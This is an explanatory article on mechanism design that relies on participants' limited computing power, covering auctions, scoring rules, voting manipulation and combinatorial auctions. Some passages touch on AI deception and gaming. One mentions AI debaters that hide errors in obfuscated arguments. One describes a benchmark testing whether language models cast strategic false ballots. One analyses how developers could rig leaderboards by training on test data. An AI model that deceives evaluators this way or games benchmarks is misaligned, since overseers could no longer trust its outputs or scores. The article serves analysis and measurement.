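# Honesty mechanisms that only work because participants are computationally bounded

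## Honesty that rests on what participants cannot compute

Mechanism design, which began in economics and is now as much a part of computer science, studies rules for making decisions from information that only the participants hold. A mechanism turns participants' reports into an outcome and payments, as an auction turns bids into a winner and a price. Participants may misreport, and much of the field is about removing their reasons to. A profitable deviation is a report or action, other than the honest one, that leaves the participant better off. A mechanism is truthful, or strategyproof, if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no participant gains by deviating alone, which is a weaker condition. Honesty can be an equilibrium in a mechanism that is not truthful, because it may be a participant's best choice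 only when everyone else is honest too.

In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Honest bidding is best for every bidder, however much computing power anyone has. Other mechanisms depend on participants being computationally bounded, which means they can finish only the calculations that their time and resources allow. For example, a manager might gain by pretending to want a certain kind of team, but have to name such a team to support the pretence, and finding one may take longer than the manager has. The mechanism no longer guarantees honesty if the manager becomes able to find a team in time. *Computer Science and Game Theory* describes a similar hope among designers of elections, who want to make a beneficial false ballot intractable to find.

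### Two rules that need no limit

A short proof shows that bidding honestly is optimal in a second-price auction. Suppose the item is worth v to a bidder and the highest rival bid is m. The bidder's own bid decides only whether they win, and if they win they pay m. Winning is worth v − m and losing is worth nothing, so they want to win when m is below v and lose when m is above it, which bidding v achieves. Bidding higher changes the result only when m lies between v and the bid, and then the bidder pays more than the item is worth to them. Bidding lower changes the result only when m lies between the bid and v, and then the bidder misses a gain of v − m. Even a bidder with unlimited computing power who had read every rival's bid in advance could do no better than bid v.

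Forecasting has a counterpart. A proper scoring rule is a payment for probability forecasts that is highest in expectation when the forecaster reports what they believe. The best-known example is the quadratic score that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Let X be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and charge a forecaster who reports q a penalty of (X − q)². A forecaster who believes the probability is p expects to pay

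p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster has no control over the first term on the right, p(1 − p), which reflects the uncertainty of the event. The second term is the added penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only at q = p. Someone who believes 70% and reports 90% expects a penalty of 0.25 instead of 0.21, a difference of 0.2 squared. Again, no amount of computing makes misreporting worthwhile, provided the forecaster cares only about the expected score and cannot influence the event.

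### A lie that exists but is hard to find

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published the example of the manager in 2004, and Othman and Sandholm's *The Cost and Windfall of Manipulability* restates it with simple numbers. A company must assemble a team with or without friends. The manager gets 1 unit of benefit from a team without friends and 0 from a team with friends, plus 3 more if the company follows a preference the manager really has. The personnel director gets 2 units from a team with friends. The company picks a team without friends if the manager asks for one, and a team with friends otherwise.

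Under this rule, a manager with no real preference should lie, because honesty brings a team with friends and a benefit of 0, and asking for a team without friends brings a benefit of 1. But the request must name the team's members. A manager who really favours such a team presumably has one in mind, while an indifferent manager has to search the staff for a group of the required size in which no two people are friends. This is the independent set problem, which is NP-hard, a term the next part of this section explains.

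If the manager fails to find a team and reports honestly, the two people together get 2. If the manager succeeds, they get 1, the same as under the best truthful rule. So the company does better with the manipulable rule than with any truthful one, as long as the lie is too hard for the manager to compute.

Othman and Sandholm found that participants' failure to find their best lies can rarely be guaranteed to improve outcomes in richer settings. Suppose a participant might be in either of two private situations, a and b, each with its own best lie leading to its own outcome, and the designer wants every missed lie to raise total welfare. If someone in situation b mistakenly files a's lie, that person gains nothing, so the others' combined welfare must be higher under a's lie than under b's. If someone in situation a files b's lie, the others' combined welfare must instead be higher under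 b's. These requirements contradict each other, so the designer can guarantee an improvement only when each participant has at most one situation worth lying about.

They also point out that a participant who cannot find the best lie won't necessarily tell the truth. The manager might submit a guess or something arbitrary. Hardness makes the best lie difficult to compute, but showing that participants will be honest takes a further argument.

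### Three grades of hardness

"Hard to compute" covers claims of very different strength, the weakest of which is NP-hardness. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can be made true or false so that every condition in a list is met, where each condition has a form like "A or B or not C". It is easy to check a proposed setting of the variables, but 30 variables have about a billion possible settings, and each further variable doubles that number.

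NP-hardness describes a problem's worst inputs. If P ≠ NP (the unproved conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly), every fast method fails on some inputs, but those inputs may never arise. In the manager example, a staff of 60 has about 4 × 10¹⁵ possible teams of 20. That number gives little protection, because ordinary search methods rule out many teams at once and settle a case of that size in well under a second.

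Even worst-case hardness is less settled than it looked a year ago. Many hardness results assumed the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT with n variables needs time growing like 2 to the power cn for some constant c > 0. In October 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic released proofs that the hypothesis is false. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the new exponent as of order n·log log n/√(log n). With base-two logarithms and no hidden constant, that is still about 0.97n at a million variables, so the theorem affects what designers may assume more than what a liar can compute today. Fortnow adds that it brings nothing new for other famous NP-hard problems such as the travelling salesman. A result from a month later supports hardness. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes proofs by the same two companies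 that an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP is true. Theorists had regarded that problem since the late 1970s as a warm-up to P versus NP itself, which remains open.

A stronger claim is that a problem is hard on typical inputs. Imagine a company of 1,024 people in which a coin flip decides whether each pair are friends. A manager can build a team with no two friends on it by going down the staff list and adding anyone who is friends with nobody chosen so far. The manager checks one person to find the first member, about two more to find the second, and about four more to find the third, so the list runs out at roughly ten members. A team of 15 usually exists, and in a company this small a computer can still find one by exhaustive search. As the company grows, the largest possible team approaches twice the size of the one the simple method finds, but for decades nobody had a fast method that reliably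 did much better. The problem is hard for nearly every company that the coin flips produce, whereas NP-hardness guarantees only that some inputs are hard.

*Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) gives Leonid Levin's definition of efficiency on typical inputs. A method is efficient on average if the chance that it runs longer than time T, on a random input of length n, is at most a polynomial in n divided by T^c, for some constant c above zero. Slow runs may happen, but the slower they are, the rarer they must be, so a method that is fast on 70% of inputs and exponentially slow on the rest does not count as efficient. Such a method would still undermine a mechanism that relies on lies being hard to find, because participants could find one 70% of the time. The designer needs a problem on which every feasible method fails nearly always, and nobody knows how to derive that from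 P ≠ NP. Bogdanov and Trevisan review results showing that certain natural proof techniques cannot do it. Nisan and Ronen (2007), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, raised this objection to manipulation-resistant mechanisms in general, noting that to their knowledge the manipulations were hard only in the worst case.

Cryptography needs a still stronger assumption, the unproved belief that a certain problem, such as factoring large numbers, is hard on almost all randomly drawn inputs. Such inputs must also be easy to produce. Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 is easy, but recovering the two factors takes longer, and the gap becomes enormous with primes of several hundred digits. Bogdanov and Trevisan call a function one-way if it is easy to compute but intractable to reverse on a random input, and no cryptographic task is possible without one. Designers have more control over the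 hard problem in a cryptographic protocol than in the team example, where it depends on who is friends with whom, because the protocol's software draws a fresh problem and can make it larger at will.

*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) lists three conditions for such a guarantee. The problem must really be hard, the participants must not have exceedingly high computing power, and they must not get an unlikely stroke of luck, which has some small probability ε. Truthfulness then becomes a claim about what feasible programs can do. *Foundations of Platform-Assisted Auctions* (2025), for instance, models each player as a Turing machine, an abstract computer, and gives them all a security parameter, a number that sets the strength of the cryptography. Definitions in this tradition usually let a player gain something from lying, but the gain must shrink faster than any fixed power of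 the parameter grows. They count only lies that a program can carry out in polynomial time.

Such assumptions can weaken. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly stated that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant methods. The two companies are withholding their methods, so someone running an auction on older cryptography cannot easily judge how much protection it still provides.

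### Interactive proofs

Some honesty guarantees concern claims instead of preferences. In an interactive proof, a strong prover can convince a weak verifier of a true claim but almost never of a false one. Suppose a colour-blind verifier holds two socks, and the prover claims that they differ in colour. The verifier hides the socks, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. The prover can always tell if the colours differ. If they match, it can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is below one in a million. Unlimited computing power does not improve those odds, just as it does not help a bidder cheat in a second-price auction. Cryptographers also use more efficient protocols, called arguments, in which a prover that could break a cryptographic assumption could convince the verifier of a false claim.

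### Limits that are not computational

A liar can fail for lack of information rather than lack of computing power. Nisan and Ronen describe a flawed auction that gives the item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. Suppose Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all three are honest, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would gain $1 million by bidding just under Bob, but Bob would then want to bid lower still. The arithmetic is easy, but Alice has to know roughly what Bob and Carol will bid, and in a sealed auction she doesn't. A faster computer wouldn't help her, though a record of Bob's past bids might.

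People may also fail to notice that lying would benefit them. *Willy Wonka Mechanisms* (2024) cites evidence of this from school-choice and matching systems, and builds on Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill's test for obvious lies. A lie is obvious if its best result is better than the best result of honesty, or its worst is better than the worst, over everything the others might report. By this test, the flawed auction has no obvious lies. If bids can be any size, honesty can at best get Alice the item free and at worst leave her with nothing, and no lie improves on either result. That may be reassuring if the bidders are people taking part once, but much less so if they are programs that estimate what rivals usually bid.

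Having to spend effort or money to work out one's own value is a separate problem, and it can upset even the second-price auction. The proof above assumed that the bidder knows v. Suppose a painting is worth 100 or 0 with equal odds, and an expert charges 10 to say which. Against a rival who bids 50, hiring the expert yields an expected profit of half of 50, minus 10, or 15, while bidding blind yields nothing. Against a rival who bids 90, the expert's advice is worth only 5 and costs 10. Whether to hire the expert therefore depends on a guess about the rival's bid, so no single strategy is best against every rival. *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (2019) credits Sandholm with this observation in 2000. *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, by Larson and Sandholm, later treated deliberation as part of each participant's strategy.

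The remaining limit on participants is the difficulty of coordinating. Truthfulness means that no participant can gain by lying alone, but two may still gain by lying together. If three bidders in a second-price auction value the item at 100, 90 and 40, the winner pays 90. If the second bidder agrees to stay out, the winner pays 40, which leaves the two of them 50 to share. This is collusion, joint behaviour that pays participants more than honest or competitive play, with or without an agreement. The calculation is easy here too, but the bidders must also find each other, agree on a split and trust the promise, which is usually what stops them. Nisan and Ronen make a similar point about bundle auctions, where other equilibria exist but participants have no apparent way to agree on one.

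Limits on computation, information, coordination and the effort of thinking are easy to confuse because they all produce behavior that looks honest from outside. Better algorithms overcome limits on computation, more data overcomes limits on information, and easier analysis reduces the effort of thinking. Participants who could not coordinate can do so once they have a way to communicate or, perhaps, once many of them run the same software.

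### When limits work against honesty

The computational limits discussed so far hinder liars, but such limits can also hinder honest participants, first by making it hard to tell whether a mechanism is truthful. Brânzei and Procaccia (2014), in *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms*, note that checking this from the rules alone is typically extremely hard and can even be undecidable, meaning that no program can settle every case. A bidder who cannot follow the proof that the second-price auction is truthful may bid below their true value and be worse off as a result.

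Brânzei and Procaccia studied how much worse outcomes become when a mechanism's truthfulness must be easy to check. In their problem, a facility is placed on a street where residents report their addresses and want it close. Putting it at the median address minimises total distance and is truthful, because a resident to the left of the median can move it only by claiming to live to the right, which pushes it further away. They considered mechanisms that are decision trees, which compare pairs of addresses and end in a location. A program can search such a tree for a profitable lie by solving a small set of linear inequalities for each resident and each pair of the tree's endpoints, in time polynomial in the size of the tree. But trees that compute the median for many residents are too big to check efficiently. Among trees of polynomial size without randomness, the best truthful ones can produce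 a total distance that exceeds the optimum by a factor of order n/log n for n residents. With random choices, the factor can be made arbitrarily close to 1. *Computer-aided verification in mechanism design* (2015) instead proposes leaving the mechanism unchanged and giving participants evidence of its incentive properties.

Reporting the truth can also be too much work. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) shows that the revelation principle fails when computation reduces a player's payoff. This classic theorem holds that whatever a mechanism achieves in equilibrium, another can achieve with honest reports. In the paper's simplest counterexample, a player gets a payoff of 1 for doing nothing and 0 for doing anything else, so no mechanism can make that player file an honest report. The example is artificial, as the paper acknowledges, but a bidder who would have to value thousands of combinations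 of goods has much the same problem.

A bounded participant may also be unable to defend a true claim. In the sock test, a prover who is also colour-blind, and knows only from the label that the colours differ, fails about as often as a liar. A similar problem arises in debates between AI systems with obfuscated arguments, where a false case contains an error that the honest side cannot find. More computing power would help honest participants in such cases, so its growth does not always favour liars.

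### Four questions for any such guarantee

The value of such a guarantee depends on what a liar must compute, how hard that is, what evidence there is that machines can do it, and who loses when they do. Under the team rule, the liar must find a group of a given size in which no two people are friends. This problem is NP-hard in general, but standard search software can easily solve it for the staff of most companies. When the manager runs this search, the manager gains 1 and the personnel director loses 2.

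## Voting rules that are hard to manipulate

An auctioneer who wants honest bids can use the second-price rule, but there is no comparable rule for elections with three or more candidates. Allan Gibbard proved this in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975. Under their theorem, a rule that picks one winner from voters' rankings, and lets each candidate win under some set of ballots, is truthful only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular voter's first choice always wins. With only two candidates, majority voting is truthful without being a dictatorship.

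In *Strategic Manipulation*, Procaccia (2021) sketches a short proof for rules that treat all candidates alike. The proof uses two properties of truthful rules. First, if every voter ranks X above Y, Y does not win. Second, if X wins, X still wins after voters change their ballots, as long as nobody moves a candidate from below X to above it.

In the three-voter case of the argument, voter 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C, voter 2 ranks them B, C, A, and voter 3 ranks them C, A, B. Suppose A wins (if B or C does, the same argument applies to another voter). Now voter 1 switches to A, C, B and voter 2 to C, A, B, matching voter 3. Nobody has moved a candidate above A, so A still wins, although two of the three voters put C first. Next, voter 2 drops A to the bottom and reports C, B, A. B cannot win, because everyone ranks C above B. C cannot win either, because then a voter whose true ranking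 was C, A, B would have gained by misreporting. So A wins again, and it still wins after voter 3 makes the same change. A now wins even though voters 2 and 3 rank it last, so it must win whenever voter 1 puts it first. The same holds for B and C, so voter 1 is a dictator.

Under any other rule, then, a voter can gain in some election by casting a false ballot. In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) asked how long a voter would need to find that ballot. They wanted rules that are easy to use but hard to manipulate. To avoid underestimating the manipulator, they assumed that this voter knows every other ballot in advance and only has to determine whether some ballot would make a chosen candidate win. Trying every possible ballot soon becomes impractical, since 20 candidates can be ranked in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways.

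### A quick method for the Borda count

For many common rules, the manipulator can skip nearly all of those rankings. Under the Borda count with four candidates, a ballot gives 3 points to its first choice, 2 to its second, 1 to its third and none to its last. In Procaccia's example, two voters rank the candidates B, A, C, D, and a third voter, whose true ranking is A, B, C, D, wants A to win.

| Candidate | Points from the first two voters | Total if the third votes A, B, C, D | Total if the third votes A, C, D, B |
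|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The greedy method of Bartholdi and colleagues fills in the ballot from the top and never goes back. The voter puts A first, giving it 7 points. B cannot go second, because it would reach 8, but C can, because it would reach only 4. B cannot go third either, because it would tie with A at 7, so D goes third and B last, and A wins by a point. If no remaining candidate fits the next place, the method reports that A cannot win. With 20 candidates, it needs at most 190 checks.

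If the method gets stuck, no ballot can elect A, provided that the highest score wins and a candidate's score cannot rise when fewer candidates stand below it on the ballot. Suppose the method gets stuck even though some other ballot would elect A. Of the candidates not yet placed, take the one ranked highest on that winning ballot and call it B. If B goes in the next free place, every candidate below it was also below it on the winning ballot, so B's score is no higher than it was there. A is first, so its score is at least as high as it was there. A therefore still beats B, and the method could have placed B after all. Bartholdi and colleagues showed that the argument also covers plurality voting (most first places wins) and two rules based on one-to-one comparisons, Copeland and maximin.

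### Rules that defeat the method

Copeland's rule scores each candidate by the number of one-on-one majority contests it wins minus the number it loses. Chess federations break ties by adding up the scores of the opponents that each player has beaten. Under this tie-break, ranking a candidate higher can also help a rival who has beaten that candidate. A candidate's score depends on more than which candidates the voter ranks below it, so the greedy method can fail.

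Bartholdi and colleagues proved that finding a winning ballot under this rule is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a proposed answer is quick to check. Their proof turns a 3-SAT problem into an election. Each variable and its negation become a pair of candidates. The other voters leave each pair tied, so the manipulator's ballot decides which of the two wins, and the loser counts as true. Each condition, such as "P or Q or not R", becomes a candidate who has beaten the three candidates it mentions and trails the manipulator's favourite by three points on the tie-break. That candidate catches up only if all three win their pairs. The favourite therefore wins outright exactly when every condition contains something true, so anyone who could always find the winning ballot could solve 3-SAT.

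This proof uses enormous elections. It turns a problem with 30 variables and 40 conditions, which an ordinary computer solves almost instantly, into an election with 1,302 candidates and about 1.7 million voters. The theorem does not show how hard manipulation is in elections that people actually hold.

The best-known rule that resists manipulation is the single transferable vote, also called instant runoff when it fills a single seat. In each round, the candidate with the fewest first-place votes drops out and those ballots pass to their next choice, until someone has a majority. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (Walsh, 2010) lists the Irish presidency, the Australian House of Representatives and the Academy Awards among the rule's uses.

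The greedy method fails here because it always puts the manipulator's favourite first, and sometimes only a ballot with another candidate first will work. Suppose that of 20 voters, eight put A first, six rank B first and A second, and six rank C first and B second. Ties go against C. A 21st voter favours A. If that voter votes honestly, A has nine votes and B and C have six each, so C drops out, its votes pass to B, and B beats A by 12 to 9. If the voter puts C first instead, C has seven votes and B drops out. B's six votes pass to A, which beats C by 14 to 7. With more candidates, a manipulator may need to keep one rival in the race for a few rounds and then another, and each change in who is eliminated affects all the later rounds. John Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that this manipulation problem is also NP-complete.

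### How often the hardness appears

Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged that their result concerns worst cases, and that real elections might be small enough, or voters' preferences regular enough, for manipulation to be easy. They added that effective shortcuts for manipulation would weaken the practical value of their idea.

In 2006 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm gave a general reason to expect that manipulations are often easy to compute. Suppose that a group of manipulators can elect either of exactly two candidates, and that neither of the two can win if the whole group ranks that candidate last and the other first. The group can then fill in its ballots arbitrarily, see who wins, rank that winner last, and try each other candidate in first place. One of these attempts elects the second possible winner. If a large share of a rule's manipulable elections have this form, the rule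 cannot be hard to manipulate in most of them. Conitzer and Sandholm's experiments found such a large share for common rules.

Other researchers asked how rare manipulable elections could be. Walsh reports a theorem by Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan for three candidates and rules that treat candidates alike and are far from dictatorial. For at least one voter, a randomly chosen false ballot helps with probability at least a constant divided by the number of voters. Three candidates allow only six ballots, which anyone can try, so computation is no obstacle there. Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz later covered any number of candidates and dropped the requirement of equal treatment. They proved that if a rule is a fixed distance away from every unmanipulable one, the share of manipulable elections is at least one over a polynomial in the numbers of voters and candidates. Such a rule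 therefore cannot make manipulable elections exponentially rare. But both results assume that voters' rankings are independent and uniformly random, and the guaranteed share can be very small.

A group's ability to manipulate an election depends on its size. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein showed, according to Walsh, that under most rules that award points by rank, a coalition much smaller than the square root of the number of voters almost never changes the result, while a much larger one almost always can. Lirong Xia and Conitzer found a similar pattern for a large class of rules that includes the single transferable vote, and under these rules the larger coalitions can also easily work out how to vote. With 10,000 voters, the threshold is around 100. Computational difficulty could protect the result only when a coalition is close to that size.

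Walsh tested how hard the single transferable vote is to manipulate. In each round of counting, his program checks whether the manipulator's vote could save the candidate about to drop out. If it could, the program explores both possibilities. A vote used to save a candidate stays with them for at least the next round, so the program cannot branch twice in a row. The number of cases therefore grows at worst like the Fibonacci numbers, by a factor of about 1.62 per candidate. For 128 candidates, that bound exceeds 10²⁶.

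The actual searches were far shorter. With 128 voters, 128 candidates and random ballots, an earlier algorithm by Conitzer, Sandholm and Jérôme Lang took an average of 6,538 seconds on a Pentium 4 to find a winning ballot or prove that none existed. Walsh's version took 177 seconds. With the number of voters fixed, the work grew by only 0.8% per added candidate. But it grew faster when the number of voters also increased. Doubling both voters and candidates from 64 to 128 increased the work 165-fold, or about 8% per added candidate. The longest searches came in elections with many voters and many candidates, where one voter could seldom change the result anyway.

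Walsh obtained similar results with correlated ballots and with two sets of real ballots. In one set, ten teams of scientists ranked 32 trajectories for NASA's Mariner spacecraft. In the other, a committee at the University of California, Irvine, ranked candidates for a faculty post. In *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (2009), Walsh conjectures that one voter can easily work out whether a false ballot would help in any election under this rule with up to a hundred voters and candidates, and few people could rank more candidates than that.

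Walsh did find hard cases in an earlier study of a different rule, the veto rule, where each voter votes against one candidate. The hard cases arose when a coalition's votes carried different weights and the other votes were so closely correlated that the election was evenly balanced. Adding one voter whose preferences were independent of the others' made manipulation easy again.

### Neural networks with incomplete polls

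All these results assume that the manipulator has seen every other ballot. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, studied voters who have only a poll. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks, in 26 sizes, to cast one strategic ballot in elections with 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates. Each network received the voter's own preferences and one of six kinds of information:

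- the number of first-place votes for each candidate
- the order of the candidates by first-place votes
- the margin in each one-to-one contest
- the order of those margins by size
- only the winner of each contest
- only the candidates who would win if everyone voted honestly

The researchers trained the networks on elections labelled with the best ballots, then measured their average gain over honest voting in new ones.

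| Rule | How it chooses | What the networks learned |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | Highly manipulable, even from the order of first-place votes alone |
| Borda | Points by rank | Highly manipulable, and smaller networks were enough than for Stable Voting |
| Black's | The candidate who beats every other one-to-one; failing that, the Borda winner | Shared much of Borda's weakness |
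| Instant runoff | Eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places | Resistant, although a fully informed voter can gain a lot |
| Nanson | Repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores | Manipulable under two of three models of voters' preferences |
| Minimax | The candidate whose worst one-to-one defeat is smallest | One of the two most resistant rules |
| Split Cycle | Ignores the weakest majority in each cycle, then picks the unbeaten candidates | One of the two most resistant rules |
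| Stable Voting | Chooses among Split Cycle winners | Barely manipulable with 11 voters, more so with 10 |

Large networks that knew only who wins each one-to-one contest could profitably manipulate all eight rules in two of the three models of voters' preferences. Knowing the margins of victory as well helped little, except under Borda and Black's. First-place totals were of little use with six candidates, except under plurality. In the third model, where voters prefer candidates close to them on a two-dimensional map, even the best networks failed to profitably manipulate Minimax, Nanson and Split Cycle.

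Nanson's rule is NP-hard to manipulate when the number of candidates can grow, but neural networks still learned to manipulate it to their advantage. Instant runoff was harder for them to manipulate, but computational hardness cannot be the reason. Six candidates allow only 720 ballots, so a voter who knew everyone else's ballot could try them all. The networks were limited by a lack of information, and even a little could help them. When given only the winner of an honest vote, they achieved 30–40% of the fully informed voter's gain under instant runoff, but almost none under Minimax or Split Cycle. For a committee that relies on this kind of protection, leaked voting intentions are a bigger concern than faster computers.

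The networks were also small, and Holliday and colleagues trained them on nine Apple computers and up to 16 cloud machines. Larger networks might make better use of the same polls. The experiment does not show what happens when a whole committee uses such software, because all the other voters were honest.

### Language models as voters

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of strategic voting by language models but contains no model results. The test has 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five candidates, under five voting rules. The model is given the other four ballots and its own assigned preferences. Depending on which of four prompts is used, it is told to vote sincerely, to get the best result it can, to remember the civic value of honesty, or to act as an expert in voting theory. A program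 checks every possible ballot to determine whether the model has found a profitable lie. Half the elections contain one. In the other half, no lie is profitable, so the test also detects models that misreport for no benefit.

The paper gives exact scores for simple strategies. When a profitable lie exists, a randomly chosen ballot is profitable 22% of the time. The rate is highest under instant runoff, at 30%, and lowest under Borda, at 13%. Worst-case theory might suggest the reverse, since the greedy method easily manipulates Borda, while manipulating instant runoff is NP-hard. In elections this small, the share of ballots that work matters more than how the difficulty of finding one grows with the number of candidates.

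Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues limit each answer to 256 tokens, which leaves little room to work through a vote count. Their test will therefore measure a model's quick reasoning more than what a software agent could do in a real committee. An agent that can run code only needs to try the 120 possible rankings of five candidates.

### What a false ballot is worth

A voter may also decide that a lie is not worth the trouble. Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, measure the benefit of lying as the number of extra copies of a voter's honest ballot needed to always do at least as well as the best false one. With m candidates and n voters, this number is m − 2 under Borda and n − 1 under instant runoff.

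In one example with 21 voters and four candidates, honest voting elects the first voter's least favourite candidate under both Borda and instant runoff. The same false ballot from that voter elects their third choice instead under either rule. Under Borda, adding two copies of the voter's honest ballot also elects the third choice. Under instant runoff, adding three copies changes nothing, and the voter needs 20 to be certain of doing as well.

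Borda therefore looks better on this measure than in the neural-network experiments. Its profitable lies are easy to find, but a voter who can bring two like-minded friends to a four-candidate election does not need to lie. Berker and colleagues also proved that no rule that treats voters alike and allows any candidate to win can guarantee a number below m − 2 for every electorate size. These are worst-case values, so they do not measure how much an average lie gains.

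### Leaderboards as elections

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) treats an AI leaderboard that combines many tests as an election, with the tests as voters that rank the models as candidates. A developer who trains a model on a test's data in effect bribes that voter to rank the model first. Finding the cheapest set of tests to train on that puts the model first overall is NP-hard if the leaderboard uses the Borda count or mean win rate (the average share of rivals that a model beats).

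That hardness gives little protection on a real leaderboard. Gordienko and colleagues examined two leaderboards. One of them, BIG-Bench Hard, has 24 tasks, so a computer can check every possible set of tasks, of which there are fewer than 17 million. They calculated the smallest number of tasks that each of its 4,507 models would need to train on to come first. The median was 22 tasks under mean win rate, 13 under a simple average of scores, and 12 under either the median score or one-to-one majorities. On the other leaderboard, which covers 57 subjects from the MMLU test, the median was 44.5 subjects under mean win rate and 16 under the simple average.

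Mean win rate thus requires a cheating developer to train on more tests, which costs more and raises the chance of detection. Both obstacles remain even if the developer can work out which tests to choose. The figures assume that training on a test is enough to put the model first on it.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The proof above needs only about 43 candidates for each 3-SAT variable, so the exponential-time hypothesis would have implied that manipulating the chess tie-break rule takes time exponential in the number of candidates in the worst case. That claim lost its support when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. The NP-completeness theorems of Bartholdi and his co-authors still stand because they do not depend on the hypothesis.

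Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, notes that a 1985 algorithm had already reduced the work for 3-SAT from 2ⁿ steps to about 1.62ⁿ. Cook also quotes Shiva Kintali's simplified version of OpenAI's proof, which brings the base as close to 1 as one likes: for any ε > 0, there is a method whose running time grows like 2^(εn) times a polynomial that depends on ε. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method that also counts the solutions. An internal Claude model found the core of that method using 14 million output tokens and no human input.

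The extra factors make the discovery useless to a manipulator for now. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate when its algorithm starts to do more than try every possibility. The version with the best bound is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store an input that large. Walsh's 2010 program would be far faster on any real election.

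If P = NP, which remains an open question, a polynomial-time method exists for finding false ballots under every rule whose winner is quick to compute, including the single transferable vote. Whether the method would be practical would again depend on the size of the polynomial.

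## Auctions for bundles of goods

Under most voting rules, finding the winner is easy and only a manipulator may face a hard calculation, but a seller with several items faces one too. Buyers often value items differently in combination. Someone might offer $200 for a television, $150 for a video recorder and $450 for both. A combinatorial auction lets buyers bid on bundles, and the seller must choose which bids to accept so that the items' total value to the buyers is as high as possible. Economists have known since the 1970s how to set payments that make honest bidding optimal, but the method works only if the seller finds the best division of the items, which is an NP-hard problem.

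### The VCG payment

The method is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. The second-price auction is its one-item case. The auctioneer finds the division of the items with the highest total value according to the bids. Each bidder then pays for the value that their presence costs the others:

payment = (others' total value if the bidder stays away) − (others' total value if the bidder takes part).

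Suppose bidder 1 wants items A and B together for 10 and has no use for either alone. Bidder 2 wants A for 9, and bidder 3 wants B for 9. The best division gives A to bidder 2 and B to bidder 3, for a total value of 18. Without bidder 2, bidder 1 would take the pair, and the others would get a total of 10. With bidder 2, they get only bidder 3's 9, so bidder 2 pays the difference of 1. Bidder 3 pays 1 for the same reason, and bidder 1 pays nothing.

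A bidder's profit is the value of what they receive minus this payment, which rearranges to

profit = (own true value + others' reported value) − (others' total value if the bidder stays away).

The bidder cannot affect the last term, so they want the division that maximises the sum in the first bracket. The auctioneer maximises exactly that sum if the bidder is honest, so lying cannot help. This holds even if bidders have unlimited computing power, but it requires the auctioneer to find the maximum. Ten bidders can share 30 items in 10³⁰ ways, and for m items it is NP-hard even to guarantee a fraction of the optimum much better than 1/√m.

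### Why shortcuts reward lying

An auctioneer who cannot find the best division might accept the highest bid first, then the next highest that still fits, and so on, and set payments with the VCG formula. In the example, bidder 1 then wins both items. The others would have had 18 without bidder 1 and now have nothing, so bidder 1 pays 18 for a pair worth 10 and loses 8, which a bid of zero would have avoided. Bidder 2 also has a reason to lie. An honest bid wins nothing, but a bid of 11 for A wins it and leaves B to bidder 3. Bidder 2 then pays 10 − 9 = 1 for an item worth 9 and gains 8.

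Nisan and Ronen call an auction reasonable if an item that only one bidder wants always goes to that bidder. They proved that an auction with VCG payments cannot be both truthful and reasonable if its allocation rule sometimes misses the best division of the goods. Unless P = NP, every fast allocation rule sometimes misses it, so the theorem applies to all of them.

The proof first shows that a truthful auction of this kind must always pick the best division its rule can produce. Suppose it picks a worse one. Some set of bids produces the better division. If the bidders switch from those bids, one at a time, to bids that greatly exaggerate the value of their share in it, the result cannot change, because otherwise one of them could gain by lying. If they then switch, one at a time, to their true values, the result still cannot change. The rule therefore picks the better division, which contradicts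 the assumption. Now suppose the rule never produces some division, and each bidder wants exactly their share in it. Their wishes don't conflict, but the rule cannot satisfy them all, so at least one bidder goes without an item that no one else wants.

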